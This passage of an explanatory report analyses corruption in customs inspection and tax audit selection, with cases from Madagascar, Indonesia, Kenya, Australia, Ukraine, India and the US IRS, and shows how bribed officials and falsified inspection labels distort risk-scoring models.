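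The losses were concentrated among a few inspectors and brokers. In a typical half-year, one inspector accounted for about a third of them and two inspectors for 55%, though not necessarily the same two each time. Three brokers accounted for about half. According to the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, a summary by three of the economists, revenue would have been 2% higher if the two most corrupt inspectors had not taken part. In the study's own figures, the increase is about 1.6% for two inspectors and 2% for three.

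### Why corrupt inspectors looked productive

A manager who ranked inspectors by the tax they collected would have put some of the most corrupt near the top. The inspector responsible for the largest losses in a half-year collected $6.5 million on average, compared with $4.8 million for inspectors as a whole. Steering gave these inspectors more of the valuable shipments, and even an undertaxed valuable shipment brings in more tax than an ordinary one.

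Suppose an honest inspector handles 25 valuable shipments and 75 ordinary ones, and collects $30,000 on each valuable one and $5,000 on each ordinary one, for an average of $11,250. A corrupt colleague handles 50 of each but collects only $22,000 on each valuable one and the same $5,000 on each ordinary one, for an average of $13,500. The colleague looks 20% better while giving away $8,000 on every valuable shipment. The amounts are invented, but the proportions of valuable shipments are close to those in the table above. When the economists looked at valuable shipments alone, they found that inspectors with more excess pairings collected less.

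Official targets could reward the same behaviour. In October 2016, customs put 15 inspectors at the port on contracts with targets for clearance time, fraud detection and revenue, according to the World Bank's *Customs Reforms in Madagascar*. An inspector who received valuable shipments and let them through unchecked would tend to do well on time and revenue. The contracts and the closer monitoring that came with them did have some effect, and customs transferred six of the 15 inspectors. The case study also reports that inspectors gamed some of the indicators, which customs then had to adjust.

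Length of service was the strongest predictor of taking part. New inspectors handled far fewer steered declarations than those who had been at the port for more than a year, probably because it takes time to build trust with brokers. In the survey, inspectors with more steered declarations were also more likely to say they knew which firms cheated. This result is based on only the 20 inspectors who could be matched to their answers, but if it is right, inspectors were not lenient because they didn't know which firms cheated.

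### The reform of November 2017

After seeing a preliminary version of the study, the director general of customs ordered internal audits, suspended the head of the IT department and punished several inspectors or pressed them to retire. The director general also moved the assignment of declarations from the IT department to GasyNet, which used its own software to choose the inspector at random from 18 November 2017.

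The immediate effect was to cut the share of declarations in significant pairings, which had been rising, almost to zero. Tax per declaration went up in the first few months.

About four months later the excess pairings came back. Whenever a broker registered a declaration, the customs system sent GasyNet an automatic notification, which prompted the random draw. IT staff had found a way to switch these notifications off for short periods, so declarations registered in the meantime never reached GasyNet. In the 2020 draft, Chalendard and colleagues describe GasyNet's draw as a second one that replaced the customs system's initial choice, so the initial choice presumably stood when no notification arrived.

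In the year after the reform, IT staff withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2%. Not all of these belonged to the scheme, and only 36% were in significant pairings. The economists think that a broker and the IT staff would agree on a time to register a shipment, and that declarations other brokers happened to file in the same period were withheld too.

### Comparing two lists

Comparing two lists revealed the withheld declarations, with no need for statistics. GasyNet had a list of the declarations to which it had assigned an inspector, and customs had a list of those that had cleared. Any declaration on the customs list but not on GasyNet's had bypassed the draw.

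The method works because the two lists came from different organisations. IT staff could stop a notification, but hiding the clearance itself would have been much harder, since the importer had paid tax on the goods and taken them out of the port. The comparison also identifies individual declarations, whereas the excess interaction share gives the same value to every declaration in a pairing, including those that reached the inspector by chance.

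Customs uncovered the manipulation only in November 2018, about eight months after the excess pairings returned. Both lists existed throughout that time, so comparing them would probably have ended the manipulation sooner. Customs receipts grew by 18.6% in 2018, so there was no sign of the problem in total revenue.

The reform year also gave the economists a better test of their method than the tax-exempt imports had, because they now knew which declarations GasyNet had assigned at random. Those declarations showed hardly any excess pairing, except during a few months when some inspectors were on strike and the rest had to share the work. The little excess pairing there was had no connection with risk, speed or recorded fraud. The old pattern returned among the withheld declarations. Their tax rates were about nine percentage points higher, their average risk score was 1.2 points higher,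 and their declared prices were further below the norm. Favoured inspectors again cleared them faster and recorded less fraud than the risk would suggest. This is hard to explain innocently, because the pattern disappeared when GasyNet made the draw and returned when IT staff switched it off.

In the raw figures, the risk-management system had sent only 4% of withheld declarations to the red lane, against 17% of the others, even though the withheld declarations had higher risk scores. Someone may have interfered with the choice of lane as well as the choice of inspector, or the switched-off notifications may have disrupted the routing, but the published data don't show which.

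The economists also argue that the old partnerships survived the reform, because brokers' withheld declarations tended to go to inspectors they had dealt with too often before it. The correlation is statistically significant but weak, at 0.09.

The reform did little to reduce revenue losses over the full year when measured against exporters' prices without a correction for weight. On this measure, the scheme cost 2.3% of revenue before November 2017 and 2.6% afterwards. It involved fewer declarations after the reform, but the undervaluation was more extreme. A withheld declaration that reached a favoured inspector would have yielded 130% more tax without the scheme. By GasyNet's valuations, however, the total loss fell from 1.1% to 0.3%, so the comparison depends heavily on which prices one trusts.

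Customs eventually stopped the withholding with better IT infrastructure, but the wider reforms weakened after a new president took office in 2019. The government replaced the director general and several other senior officers, and the performance contracts became much less effective. Key IT staff kept their jobs, which the World Bank case study describes as a risk to the system's integrity.

### What the study could not see

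The economists never observed a bribe, but infer the payments from the pattern of assignments, the lenient treatment and what the auditor, the inspectors and the port manager told them. They do not know who started the scheme or how the participants divided the money. Court cases might have revealed some of this, but Raballand reported in a slide presentation, *Some lessons of customs reforms in Madagascar*, that it was almost impossible to bring inspectors to trial, partly because of corruption in the courts.

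The method also misses corruption that does not require steering, such as a broker making a deal with whichever inspector the draw assigns. If every inspector at the port would take the same bribe, brokers would have no reason to prefer one over another, and the excess interaction share would be close to zero despite widespread corruption. An agency that relied on this measure alone could conclude that such a port was clean. The measure works best in a place like Toamasina, where some inspectors took part and others did not.

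GasyNet's scoring model is proprietary, and the study used its scores without testing how the company produced them or whether inspection results fed back into them. Steered declarations had higher risk scores than the rest, so the scheme evidently did not disguise these shipments as low-risk. It succeeded because the inspectors ignored the warnings. The missing fraud records, like the false entries at Rotterdam, could distort a model's scores only if the inspection results were later used to train it.

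## Changing the targeting rules in customs

The scheme at Toamasina relied on inspectors who ignored the risk scores and did not change the scores themselves. An official who can edit the targeting rules may not need a bribed inspector, because the right edit gets the goods released before anyone opens them. The rules apply after the model produces its score, so the official can change which shipments are inspected without changing the model.

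### What an edit changes at once

In the made-up SAGAR example, a third recorded fraud raised an importer's score to 0.0115, above the 0.01 threshold for the strict lanes. Raising the threshold to 0.012 would release the importer's next shipment. It would also release every other declaration with a score between the two thresholds, and a manager would probably notice the fall in inspections. Adding the importer to an exemption list would affect only that company. A rule set can also fix the share of a company's declarations that go to the red lane. Cutting that share from 90% to 20% would release most of the company's goods while leaving enough inspections for its record to look normal.

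After any of these edits, the model still gives the importer a score of 0.0115. An auditor who tested the model on past cases would measure the same accuracy as before and would have to compare the rule set with its earlier versions to find the change.

### What it changes later

The edit affects the model only when the agency retrains it. Officers record outcomes only for the shipments they check, so the model learns only about cases the system selected, a condition known as selective labels. Suppose a company files 200 declarations a year and 20 of them, spread evenly, are fraudulent. Suppose also that inspectors are honest and find every fraud in the shipments they open.

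| Share sent to the red lane | Inspected | Frauds found | Frauds per declaration filed | Frauds per declaration inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 18 | 9% | 10% |
| 20% | 40 | 4 | 2% | 10% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | unknown |

SAGAR's formula divides frauds found by declarations filed, so cutting the red-lane share from 90% to 20% would lower the importer's fraud rate from 9% to 2% within a year, even though every label is true. If a model were trained only on inspected declarations, the rate in its data would stay at 10%, but it would have fewer cases to learn from. With a full exemption, it would have no new cases, and its predictions would depend on the company's old record or on what similar importers do.

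The same arithmetic can work against a company. If two importers cheat equally often, but officers inspect 90% of one's shipments and 20% of the other's, the first will have a recorded fraud rate more than four times as high. An official who raised a company's red-lane share to put pressure on it would also produce evidence that seemed to justify the extra inspections.

The distortion is greater when the company knows which shipments will go through unopened. Suppose it can steer its 20 fraudulent shipments into the 10% that the rules release. Officers then open 180 honest shipments and correctly record "no fraud found" for each, so the company appears heavily inspected and completely clean.

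### The rule set in the PT Blueray case

Two criminal trials in Jakarta in 2026 dealt with bribes from PT Blueray Cargo, a logistics company, to officials who controlled the targeting rule set at Indonesian customs. The enforcement and investigation directorate draws up the rule set, and a separate IT directorate loads it into the system that selects goods.

In VOI's *The Case of the Imported Goods Investigated by the KPK*, Iskandar Sitorus of the watchdog group Indonesian Audit Watch traces the power to set parameters to instruction INS-1/BC/2025, which he says lets the enforcement directorate and related central and regional units prepare and update them. The instruction's text covers parcels, however, so it may not have governed Blueray's sea cargo. Prosecutors also say the enforcement directorate drafted and approved the rules, so Sitorus's point about who controlled the parameters does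 not depend on this instruction.

The Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) gave its first account in February 2026. According to VOI's *KPK Reveals There is a Quota of Rp7 Billion Per Month*, the commission suspected that the scheme began in October 2025. Two customs intelligence officials, Orlando Hamonangan and Sisprian Subiaksono, allegedly agreed with Blueray's owner, John Field, and two of its managers on how the company's goods would enter the country. Orlando then told staff to adjust the red-lane parameters and draft a rule set "at 70 percent", which the enforcement directorate sent to the IT directorate for loading. The KPK alleged that suspected counterfeit and illegal goods came in without inspection as a result.

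The indictment, which prosecutors read on 6 May 2026, begins with earlier events. VOI's *Director General of Customs Djaka Budi Utama Appears in the Prosecution* describes the first contact as a restaurant meeting around May 2025 between Field and Rizal, the director of enforcement and investigation. In July, senior customs officials met cargo businesses at a Jakarta hotel. Field later complained to Orlando that more of Blueray's goods were going to the red lane and waiting in port. Orlando referred Field to a subordinate, Fillar Marindra, and ordered Fillar to write a rule set that adjusted the red-lane percentage for importers considered high-risk, including Blueray. Orlando, Sisprian and Rizal approved it in turn, but these levels of approval offered little protection if all three were taking Blueray's money.

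Prosecutors also said that Fillar sent Blueray's operations manager a file of confidential data showing which importers the rule set was sending to the red and green lanes. The company allegedly used it to work out which seaports were safest for its goods. Such a leak would be valuable even if the rule set gave Blueray no special treatment.

The indictment alleged bribes of Rp61.3 billion (about $3.7 million) between July 2025 and January 2026, plus Rp1.8 billion in entertainment and luxury goods. VOI's *Boss of Blueray Cargo Charged with Bribe to Customs and Excise* quotes the indictment on one payment of Rp8.2 billion, made at customs headquarters in July 2025. Rizal allegedly received Rp2 billion, Sisprian Rp1 billion and Orlando Rp450 million, together less than half of that payment.

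### Arrests and sentences

On 4 February 2026, the KPK detained 17 people, 12 of them customs employees and five from Blueray, according to The Jakarta Post's *Scandal closes in on Djaka, customs outsource gains traction* (2026). The KPK named Rizal, Sisprian, Orlando, Field and the two Blueray managers as suspects. Investigators seized cash and gold worth Rp40.5 billion and put Blueray's total payments at Rp91.3 billion, about 50% more than the indictment did. VOI's *Customs Case Is No Longer Just About Blueray* reported that the KPK later arrested another customs official, Budiman Bayu Prasojo, who denied taking Blueray's money but admitted receiving funds from cigarette businesses.

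Field and the two managers went on trial first. VOI's *Boss Blueray Cargo Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison* reports that prosecutors asked for three years in prison for Field, though the headline wrongly gives this as the sentence. The court sentenced him to two years on 10 July. CNN Indonesia's *KPK Tak Banding, Putusan Bos Blueray Suap Pejabat Bea Cukai Inkrah* (2026) reports that the KPK did not appeal and the sentence became final.

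The three officials had a separate trial on charges of accepting bribes and other illegal gifts worth Rp78.81 billion in total. On 12 November, the court found them guilty. Jawa Pos' *Eks Direktur Penindakan dan Penyidikan Bea Cukai Divonis 9 Tahun* (2026) gives the sentences:

| Official | Post | Prosecutors sought | Sentence | Repayment ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizal | Director of enforcement and investigation | 11½ years | 9 years | Rp15.7 billion |
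| Sisprian Subiaksono | Head of the intelligence subdirectorate | 10 years | 7 years | Rp7.4 billion, 150,000 Singapore dollars and 10,000 US dollars |
| Orlando Hamonangan | Head of a customs intelligence section | 7½ years | 6 years | Rp5.56 billion |

The court also fined each of them Rp1 billion. By 23 November the judgment was final, and the KPK was preparing to move the three to prison, as CNN Indonesia's *Putusan Inkrah, KPK Segera Eksekusi 3 Eks Pejabat Bea Cukai ke Penjara* (2026) reported.

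### Did the goods escape inspection?

Evidence from the first trial is hard to reconcile with the claim that Blueray's goods came in unchecked. Fillar testified on 3 June that the order was to keep Blueray's red-lane rate above 70%. VOI reported that data shown in court put the actual rate above 80% on average from July 2025 to January 2026, and VOI's *Alleged Bribery at Customs Becomes a Question* gives a range of 80 to 90%. If Fillar was right, the rule set sent most of the company's declarations to inspection.

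Both reports rely on R. Gautama, a counter-intelligence analyst who commented on the trial. Gautama argued that a company that pays and still faces inspections, obstacles and threats looks more like a victim of extortion than an ordinary briber. Another witness, Sri Pangestuti, had heard Field complain of paying without getting better treatment. *Blueray Cargo Bribery Case Leads to More Than a Thousand Layoffs* (Nugraha, 2026) reports Field's defence that customs officials forced the payments.

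Extortion is plausible because an official who controls a company's red-lane percentage can raise it, wait for a complaint and charge to lower it again. Field's complaint in 2025 that more goods were going to the red lane would be consistent with this. But it does not show that anyone had raised the percentage to extract payment, and a defendant facing prison had an obvious reason to describe the payments as forced. According to Gautama, the trial also linked the setting of targeting parameters to several other importers. If so, officials may have been taking payments over inspection rates from more companies, whether for favours or to spare them harm.

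A high red-lane rate is also consistent with the prosecutors' version. Blueray gained if the rule set lowered its rate, but VOI's trial reports give no figure for the months before July 2025. A cut from nearly 100% to 85% would have helped an importer with many containers.

The seven-month average could also conceal a larger cut. Suppose the rule set took effect in October, as the KPK first alleged, and Blueray's rate was 95% from July to September and 70% from October to January. With the same number of declarations each month, the average is:

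(3 × 95% + 4 × 70%) ÷ 7 = 80.7%

This is above 80%, as the court heard, even though the rate fell to exactly 70%. The explanation fails if the 80 to 90% range applies to every month.

If Blueray could use the leaked data to send its riskiest shipments through the safest ports, the 10 to 20% that went through the green lane without inspection may have included most of the illegal goods. A red-lane assignment also achieves little if the inspection is superficial. The indictment alleged that Rizal, Sisprian and Orlando helped Blueray's goods through by not supervising and inspecting them in detail. If so, the scheme would have worked much like Toamasina's, with officers failing to act on the system's selections.

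The Jakarta Post reported investigators' claim that the altered parameters let Blueray's shipments consistently bypass stricter inspection. That claim looks too strong if at least four in five of the shipments went to the red lane. The figures are compatible with a narrower claim, that some illegal goods got through because of a combination of green-lane releases, leaked data and careless checks, but supporting it would require evidence about individual shipments.

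### What the court decided

The judges partly accepted that the pressure had come from customs. The presiding judge, Brelly Yuniar, said that the Blueray defendants had committed a crime, but not entirely on their own initiative (Simanjuntak, 2026, *Bos Blueray Cargo Divonis Lebih Rendah*). In their reasons, the judges also said that two meetings between customs officials and ten cargo businesses had breached the code of ethics (Simanjuntak, 2026, *Sidang Korupsi Impor, Hakim Nilai Pertemuan Pejabat Bea Cukai dan Pengusaha*).

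They also described regular payments to several officials. Simanjuntak (2026), in *Hakim Ungkap Setoran Rutin Bos Blueray ke Pejabat Bea Cukai*, gives a figure of Rp3 billion a month for the director general of customs, Djaka Budi Utama, who was not a defendant in either trial.

In November, the court convicted the three officials under Articles 12(a) and 12B of the anti-corruption law. Article 12(a) covers an official who accepts a gift knowing, or having reason to suspect, that the giver wants a breach of duty in return, even if the official never carries out the breach. The court could therefore convict without deciding whether the rule set reduced Blueray's inspections, or whether 70% was meant as a minimum or a maximum. Article 12B covers gifts connected to an official's position and does not require a successful change to the rules either.

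It is unclear from the reported verdicts whether the judges accepted the prosecutors' account of the rule set. The convictions establish that the officials took bribes, and the judges' comment on initiative suggests that Blueray was not simply buying a service. The court did not convict the officials of extortion, a separate offence under Article 12(e) of the same law.

The reports on Blueray describe percentages and parameters but do not mention a trained model. If customs trained one on these inspection results, the effect would depend on which version of events is true. If officers carefully inspected 80 to 90% of the company's declarations, the record would be unusually complete. If the riskiest goods were diverted to the green lane, the labels would be true but misleading. Superficial checks would produce false labels. If officials had raised the red-lane rate to extract money, a formula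 like SAGAR's would overstate Blueray's risk compared with importers that officers seldom inspected. An agency would need to find out which version is true before using the data, for example by comparing the goods found in later checks with the original inspection results.

### Changing a lane without changing the rules

The convicted Rotterdam selector could clear an orange container without editing a rule set or finding an approver. But an officer who works this way has to act on every shipment, and each decision leaves a separate entry. A company-wide parameter keeps working until someone changes it, even when the corrupt official is off work.

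On 7 August 2026, US prosecutors in San Diego announced a nine-year sentence for a former border officer, according to FreightWaves' *Ex-CBP officer used emoji code*. They said that the officer let smugglers' vehicles into the country without the required checks, for at least $10,000 each time. The officer also sent the smugglers duty schedules and lane assignments, so they could choose the right line of traffic themselves. The case involved no reported change to a risk profile.

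The smugglers or importers in Rotterdam, San Diego and, according to the prosecutors, Jakarta obtained inside information, among other things. Comparing old and new versions of a rule set would not reveal such a leak, because the rules stay the same and the recipient adapts to them. Access logs might show that an employee had opened the relevant file. The only sign in the inspection data might be that a company's goods began arriving at ports, or under importer names, that the rules treated as low-risk. An honest company looking for faster clearance could make the same change.

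## Tampering with tax records and audit selection

Tax staff can change a taxpayer's account or audit result years after the taxpayer earned the income, while customs officers have little time to interfere with a shipment because the goods usually leave the port within days. The longer period gives an insider more opportunities to tamper, but a second auditor can also check the accounts long after a shipping container would have been emptied.

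### How tax data differ from customs data

Most tax data come from taxpayers and from third parties such as employers and banks. A customs inspector can check an importer's own declaration by opening the container, but an auditor has to check a return against accounts, bank statements and third-party reports. Those reports limit what an insider can achieve by altering a return, because the employer or bank has its own copy of the figures. They offer less protection when the return comes from a cash business, because its customers report nothing.

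Audits are rare and slow. For the 2019 tax year, the IRS examined 0.1% of large, complex partnerships with assets above $10 million, according to TIGTA. Audits that its large-business division closed in the 2023 fiscal year took more than a year on average. For individual returns, the model that suggests issues to auditors was last run on 2021 returns in February 2023, about four months after the first audits of those returns could begin. The only audits of 2021 returns that could have informed that run were those opened and closed within those months.

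The earliest results are also unrepresentative, because audits that end with no change tend to close sooner. Suppose 100 audits will eventually produce 40 "no change" results and 60 adjustments. If 30 of the 40 and 20 of the 60 close in the first year, the no-change rate among closed audits will be 60%, although the true rate is 40%. A model trained on those first-year results would underestimate evasion even if every auditor were honest. An official could also keep a client's result out of the training data by keeping the audit open.

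Staff can interfere with the taxpayer's ledger (what the taxpayer owes and has paid), the list of risky taxpayers, the choice of returns to audit, the assignment of the auditor, and the adjustment recorded at the end. Some of these steps normally involve discretion. At the IRS, people review the corporate model's output before returns reach auditors, and an examiner and manager can add or remove issues that the individual model recommends. A corrupt examiner could therefore drop a suspicious item without changing the score.

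### Altered accounts and audit results in Kenya and Australia

In May 2019, Kenya's tax agency suspended 75 employees, 61 of them from its domestic tax department. Kenya Revenue Authority's *Staff Interdicted for Abetting Tax Evasion* (2019) lists the suspected practices, which included fraudulently amending tax returns and improperly issuing certificates of tax compliance. The agency had investigated for four months, while law enforcement covertly helped trace money and communications. According to Reuters' *Kenya arrests 75 tax officials on suspicion of corruption* (2019), the authorities had arrested the staff but not charged them. An anonymous source in Nation's *Arrests show the rot that is Kenya Revenue Authority* alleged widespread manipulation of iTax, the agency's electronic tax system, to help importers and wholesalers evade value-added tax. These accusations do not establish that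 anyone altered a particular return.

An earlier Kenyan case did end in a conviction. Robert Maina Ngumi managed audits of wholesalers and retailers, including an in-depth audit of one company's records for 2008 to 2012. According to Kenya Law's *Republic v Ngumi* (2020), Ngumi was charged with taking $1,100 as an inducement to issue a letter cutting the company's arrears from about 440 million shillings to 18.6 million. Kenyans.co.ke's *Ex-KRA manager facing prison sentence over multi-million scam* reports that prosecutors said Ngumi demanded 15 million shillings in total, and that anti-corruption detectives caught Ngumi in a sting. The magistrate fined Ngumi 2 million shillings, with 18 months in prison if the fine was not paid.

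The conviction was for soliciting and receiving bribes, so it does not establish which tax figure was right. An official who wants a bribe can inflate the initial assessment, so the lower figure may have been more accurate.

In a more recent case, prosecutors charged a customer care officer in Kisumu with taking 500,000 shillings to alter an audit. Gichigi (2025) reported in *KRA officer charged with receiving Sh500K bribe to alter tax audit* that the officer denied the charge. Customer care staff do not normally conduct audits, so altering one would probably require unusually wide system access or an accomplice.

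Wenfeng Wei, an Australian auditor, already had the access he needed to reduce tax debts. In May 2016, he began auditing a businessman, Raymond Shlemon, and Shlemon's company. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that Wei received $100,000 in cash that August. It also reported that he reduced personal and business tax debts by millions of dollars over six years, and stopped only when he was arrested.

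Wei opened restricted data about Shlemon and related entities more than 500 times, according to federal prosecutors in CDPP's *Commonwealth bribery sentence appeal matter*. The tax office's systems evidently recorded this activity, but the records did not end the scheme early. Wei also looked up associates' competitors, and lost an appeal against a five-year prison sentence, according to Partis in *Bribery, brothels, breaches of confidence*.

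### Ukraine's list of risky taxpayers

When a Ukrainian company sells goods, it registers a tax invoice that the buyer can use to reduce its own VAT bill. A risk-monitoring system called SMKOR identifies invoices for suspension. After complaints about these suspensions, the Business Ombudsman Council, which takes up companies' disputes with the state, investigated them in *SMKOR as VAT administration system* (2023). If a company meets certain risk criteria, the tax service can put it on a list and block its invoices. Commissions in regional tax offices decide which companies to add or remove, so a bribe can change the outcome without anyone altering the software.

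Transparency International Ukraine's *The case of bribery by Kharkiv tax officer Olena Zubko* describes one such bribe. On 18 January 2024, the commission in Kharkiv listed the company Ocean Foods, and the listing almost stopped its business. The company's representative asked Zubko for help. Zubko had no power over the list, so she brought in a businessman, Vitalii Hovorukha, who offered money to a department head in the tax office. The commission then decided in the company's favour, and those involved received $55,000.

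Investigators searched Hovorukha's home on 14 February, less than four weeks after the listing, and seized the money. Zubko and Hovorukha pleaded guilty to aiding the bribery. In August 2024, Ukraine's anti-corruption court gave Zubko two years' probation and Hovorukha one.

The National Anti-Corruption Bureau gives a different account of how the scheme started. According to its *Corruption at Kharkiv region tax office*, the department head pressed the company to pay, and some of the money was for the head of the regional tax office, who was supposed to secure the final decision. The bureau reported a guilty verdict against the department head and named the regional head as a suspect.

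In a larger case, NABU's *Corruption in Tax Service* alleges that a network of more than 200 companies issued 15 billion hryvnias' worth of false invoices between 2020 and 2023 so that real businesses could reduce their tax. The deputy head of the Poltava tax office chaired the commission that suspended invoices, and allegedly made sure it decided in the network's favour. NABU also accuses a former acting head of the national tax service of protecting the network. Detectives decrypted records that tax officials had kept of their illicit income. Prosecutors have since completed the pre-trial investigation, according to UNN's *SAPO and NABU have completed the investigation into the corruption scheme*, but this is not a verdict.

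Some companies that paid to leave the list may not have belonged on it. According to NACP's *Tax reform*, about 60% of the complaints that entrepreneurs sent to the Business Ombudsman Council in 2024 and early 2025 concerned tax, including listings and blocked invoices. These complaints do not prove that the listings were wrong, but an honest company whose invoices are blocked has as much reason to pay as a dishonest one. The Kharkiv convictions do not establish whether Ocean Foods was an honest company.

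### Leaks from India's anonymous assessments

India's tax department launched its Faceless Assessment Scheme in October 2019 to prevent deals between taxpayers and the officers who assess them by removing direct contact between them. In February 2025, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) opened a case against nine people, including a deputy commissioner and two tax inspectors, over an alleged attempt to sabotage the scheme.

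ThePrint's *Faceless assessment 'scam'* reports the tax department's allegation that the deputy commissioner sent an intermediary lists of assessing officers, pending cases and the sums at stake. The intermediary allegedly passed them to a network of accountants, who offered taxpayers favourable settlements or faster refunds. The network needed accurate information about each case to do this, and the complaint describes leaks rather than altered records.

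A taxpayer's complaint exposed the alleged scheme. In March 2023, a member of a cooperative in Gujarat received a WhatsApp call promising a good result in a pending case. The member did not accept the offer, and a formal notice from the tax department arrived soon after. The caller's number belonged to the intermediary's driver, and a search in October 2024 found messages between the intermediary and the deputy commissioner. The notice might have been a punishment for refusing or simply the next routine step in the case.

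The CBI arrested the deputy commissioner and an accountant in April 2025, and a court ordered them held in custody for three days, according to PTI's *Delhi court sends I-T Dept officer CA to 3-day custody* (2025). The CBI said in a statement reproduced by Taxguru that searches had found evidence of payments and that the investigation was continuing.

If the allegations are true, this was a scheme without steering, which the measure used at Toamasina would probably have missed.

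### The random audits of James Comey and Andrew McCabe

In the United States, someone was suspected of deliberately picking two people for audit. The IRS's National Research Program, which audits a random sample of returns to measure how well taxpayers comply, selected the 2017 return of former FBI director James Comey and the 2019 return of his former deputy, Andrew McCabe. Both had angered President Donald Trump over the FBI's Russia investigation. According to The Trusted Professional's *TIGTA Report*, Trump's former chief of staff said that Trump had repeatedly talked of getting the IRS on them.

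TIGTA reviewed the selection in 2022. A computer's random draw starts from a number called a seed, and anyone who runs the same program on the same list with the same seed will get the same sample. At the IRS's request, a contractor who had played no part in the original selection repeated each week's draw, and every return matched the original samples. TIGTA also found no malicious code that would have forced the selection of a particular taxpayer.

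The weakness was in a later step, when the IRS cut the original samples of more than 10,900 returns to 4,000 because it did not have the resources to audit them all. Officials did not record the seeds for this second draw before starting it, so someone could have tried several and kept one that retained a particular return. If every return had the same chance of staying in, about 37%, this would have taken fewer than three tries on average. Repeating the draw with that seed would produce the same subsample, so it would not reveal the tampering.

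This trick could only have kept someone the original draw had already selected. Eric Toder, a former Treasury tax economist, made the same point in The Hill's *Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits* and added that he was "99.99 percent sure" there had been no foul play.

TIGTA also found a programming error dating from 2010. For most returns, the program went back to an earlier place in its file of random numbers instead of taking the next number, so some of the returns it selected differed from those the sampling plan would have selected. The contractor's matching results show only that the program ran as written, not that it followed the plan. An error that old is very unlikely to have been aimed at Comey or McCabe.

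The coincidence is less remarkable than it looks. In the group of taxpayers most likely to be selected, the odds were one in 138 for 2017 and one in 202 for 2019, according to Law & Crime's *IRS Watchdog Clears Ex-Commissioner of Impropriety in 'Random' Audits of Trump Foes*. If both men were in that group, the chance of selecting those two returns was about one in 28,000. But an audit of some other prominent opponent would have raised the same suspicion. If the group included 50 such people, the chance of selecting at least one in each year would be about 7%. The number 50 is invented, and the true number depends on who counts as an opponent.

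The inspector general concluded that the original selection was random and found no evidence of misconduct, but said it was examining further how officials chose the later seeds. Charles Rettig, the IRS commissioner when the agency selected McCabe's return, denied any involvement. He took office about eight months after selection for 2017 had begun. Accounting Today's *Comey and McCabe weren't targeted for tax audits, TIGTA finds* reported that the contractor had confirmed the selection was random, but that claim is too strong for the subsamples.

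A random sample is harder to reproduce when a model helps select it. FedScoop reported that in its pilot of AI sampling, the IRS chose 4,000 returns with the new method and 4,000 with the traditional one. To reproduce the AI-assisted sample, a reviewer would need the model and its settings as well as the seed, and would rely on documentation that GAO found incomplete.

### What a model could learn from these records

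None of these investigations reported an altered model, so any effect on a model is an inference. The effect would depend first on whether the agency trains on audit results. The IRS models that TIGTA examined in 2025 looked for unusual patterns in current returns and did not use labels from past audits, so a false audit result would not enter their training data. A falsely amended return could, but a few among all the country's individual returns would hardly change what the models learned. The client would benefit more directly, because a return that staff had amended to look ordinary would receive a lower score.

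If a model learns from audits, a reduced assessment could falsify the amount a company owed while leaving it correctly labelled as owing extra tax. If Kenya's tax agency had recorded the lower figure in Ngumi's case, the company would still have counted as owing extra tax, but a model that predicts revenue, as GraphFC does in customs, would have learned from 4% of the original sum. If the original sum was right, the model would underestimate what similar companies owed.

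A few false results could matter more in tax than in a large customs database, because there are fewer audits to learn from. By April 2024, the IRS had selected for audit 82 large partnership returns from 2021 that its model rated high-risk. Two false results would be 2.4% of the labels from those audits, compared with 0.02% in the earlier example of 20 false labels among 100,000 customs inspections.

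If an agency used a company's removal from the Ukrainian list as a label for "low risk", a model would treat Ocean Foods as cleared. Changing the label back to "risky" could also be wrong, since the bribe does not show that the original listing was correct. An analyst would do better to leave Ocean Foods out of the training data until someone had independently audited the company.

The IRS bases the Discriminant Index Function, its older score for choosing returns to audit, on research audits. When one in 138 taxpayers is selected for a research audit, each audited return represents 138 taxpayers in an estimate of compliance, and returns from groups with a lower chance of selection represent more. A bribed examiner who wrongly recorded "no change" in a research audit would therefore probably distort the score more than one who did so in an ordinary audit.

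## How false inspection results mislead the model

An inspector who finds fraud in a shipment but records "no fraud found" lowers the fraud rate that a model learns for that importer. One false entry usually has little effect. The effect depends on how many of the importer's violations are recorded as clean, which depends on how many of its shipments reach a corrupt inspector.

### How far the learned rate falls

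Let p be the importer's true violation rate and h the share of its violations that inspectors record as clean. The label flipping here is one-sided, because inspectors record the honest shipments correctly. Out of N inspected shipments, pN contain a violation and the records show (1 − h)pN of them. A model that tracks this importer alone therefore learns:

learned rate = (1 − h) × p

If the agency inspects only importers at or above a threshold t, inspections stop once h is greater than 1 − t/p.

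Suppose a port has 16 inspectors, as Toamasina does, and an importer there cheats on 30% of its shipments (p = 0.30). If inspections stop when the learned rate falls below 0.20, more than a third of the violations must go unrecorded. When the software assigns shipments at random, a single corrupt inspector gets 1/16 of the importer's shipments (h = 1/16). The learned rate is then 0.28, and the importer gains almost nothing. If someone steers 40% of the importer's shipments to that inspector, the learned rate drops to 0.18 and inspections stop. Without steering, five corrupt inspectors would lower the rate only to 0.206, so the importer would need a sixth. An importer that can pay someone to steer its shipments may therefore need only two accomplices, that person and one inspector, instead of six.

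The number of accomplices depends heavily on how far the importer starts above the threshold:

| True violation rate | Share of violations to hide | Corrupt inspectors needed out of 16, without steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | more than 9% | 2 |
| 0.25 | more than 20% | 4 |
| 0.30 | more than 33% | 6 |
| 0.40 | more than 50% | 9 |
| 0.60 | more than 67% | 11 |

False labels are most useful to an importer that cheats just often enough to be selected for inspection. An importer that cheats on most of its shipments would probably do better to bribe whoever releases them.

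The formula assumes that the true rate stays constant, that honest inspectors find every violation, and that corrupt ones hide every violation. If honest inspectors find only 80% of violations, the importer's recorded rate starts at 0.24, and poisoning the data takes only three corrupt inspectors instead of six.

The third assumption probably overstates the danger. At Toamasina, inspectors recorded fraud in 13% of the steered declarations, and the scheme lowered that rate by an estimated three percentage points or so. This implies that favoured inspectors hid roughly three of every 16 frauds, or about a fifth. If an inspector received 40% of the example importer's shipments and hid a fifth of the violations, the learned rate would fall only to 0.28. However, the three points are an average, and some pairs of inspectors and brokers may have hidden far more.

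### Pooling with similar importers

Few models track an importer entirely by itself. A decision tree, for instance, sorts past cases into groups, called leaves, and gives every case in a leaf the average outcome of that leaf. If the importer's own shipments make up a share w of the leaf, and the recorded violation rate of the others is q, then:

learned rate = w(1 − h)p + (1 − w)q

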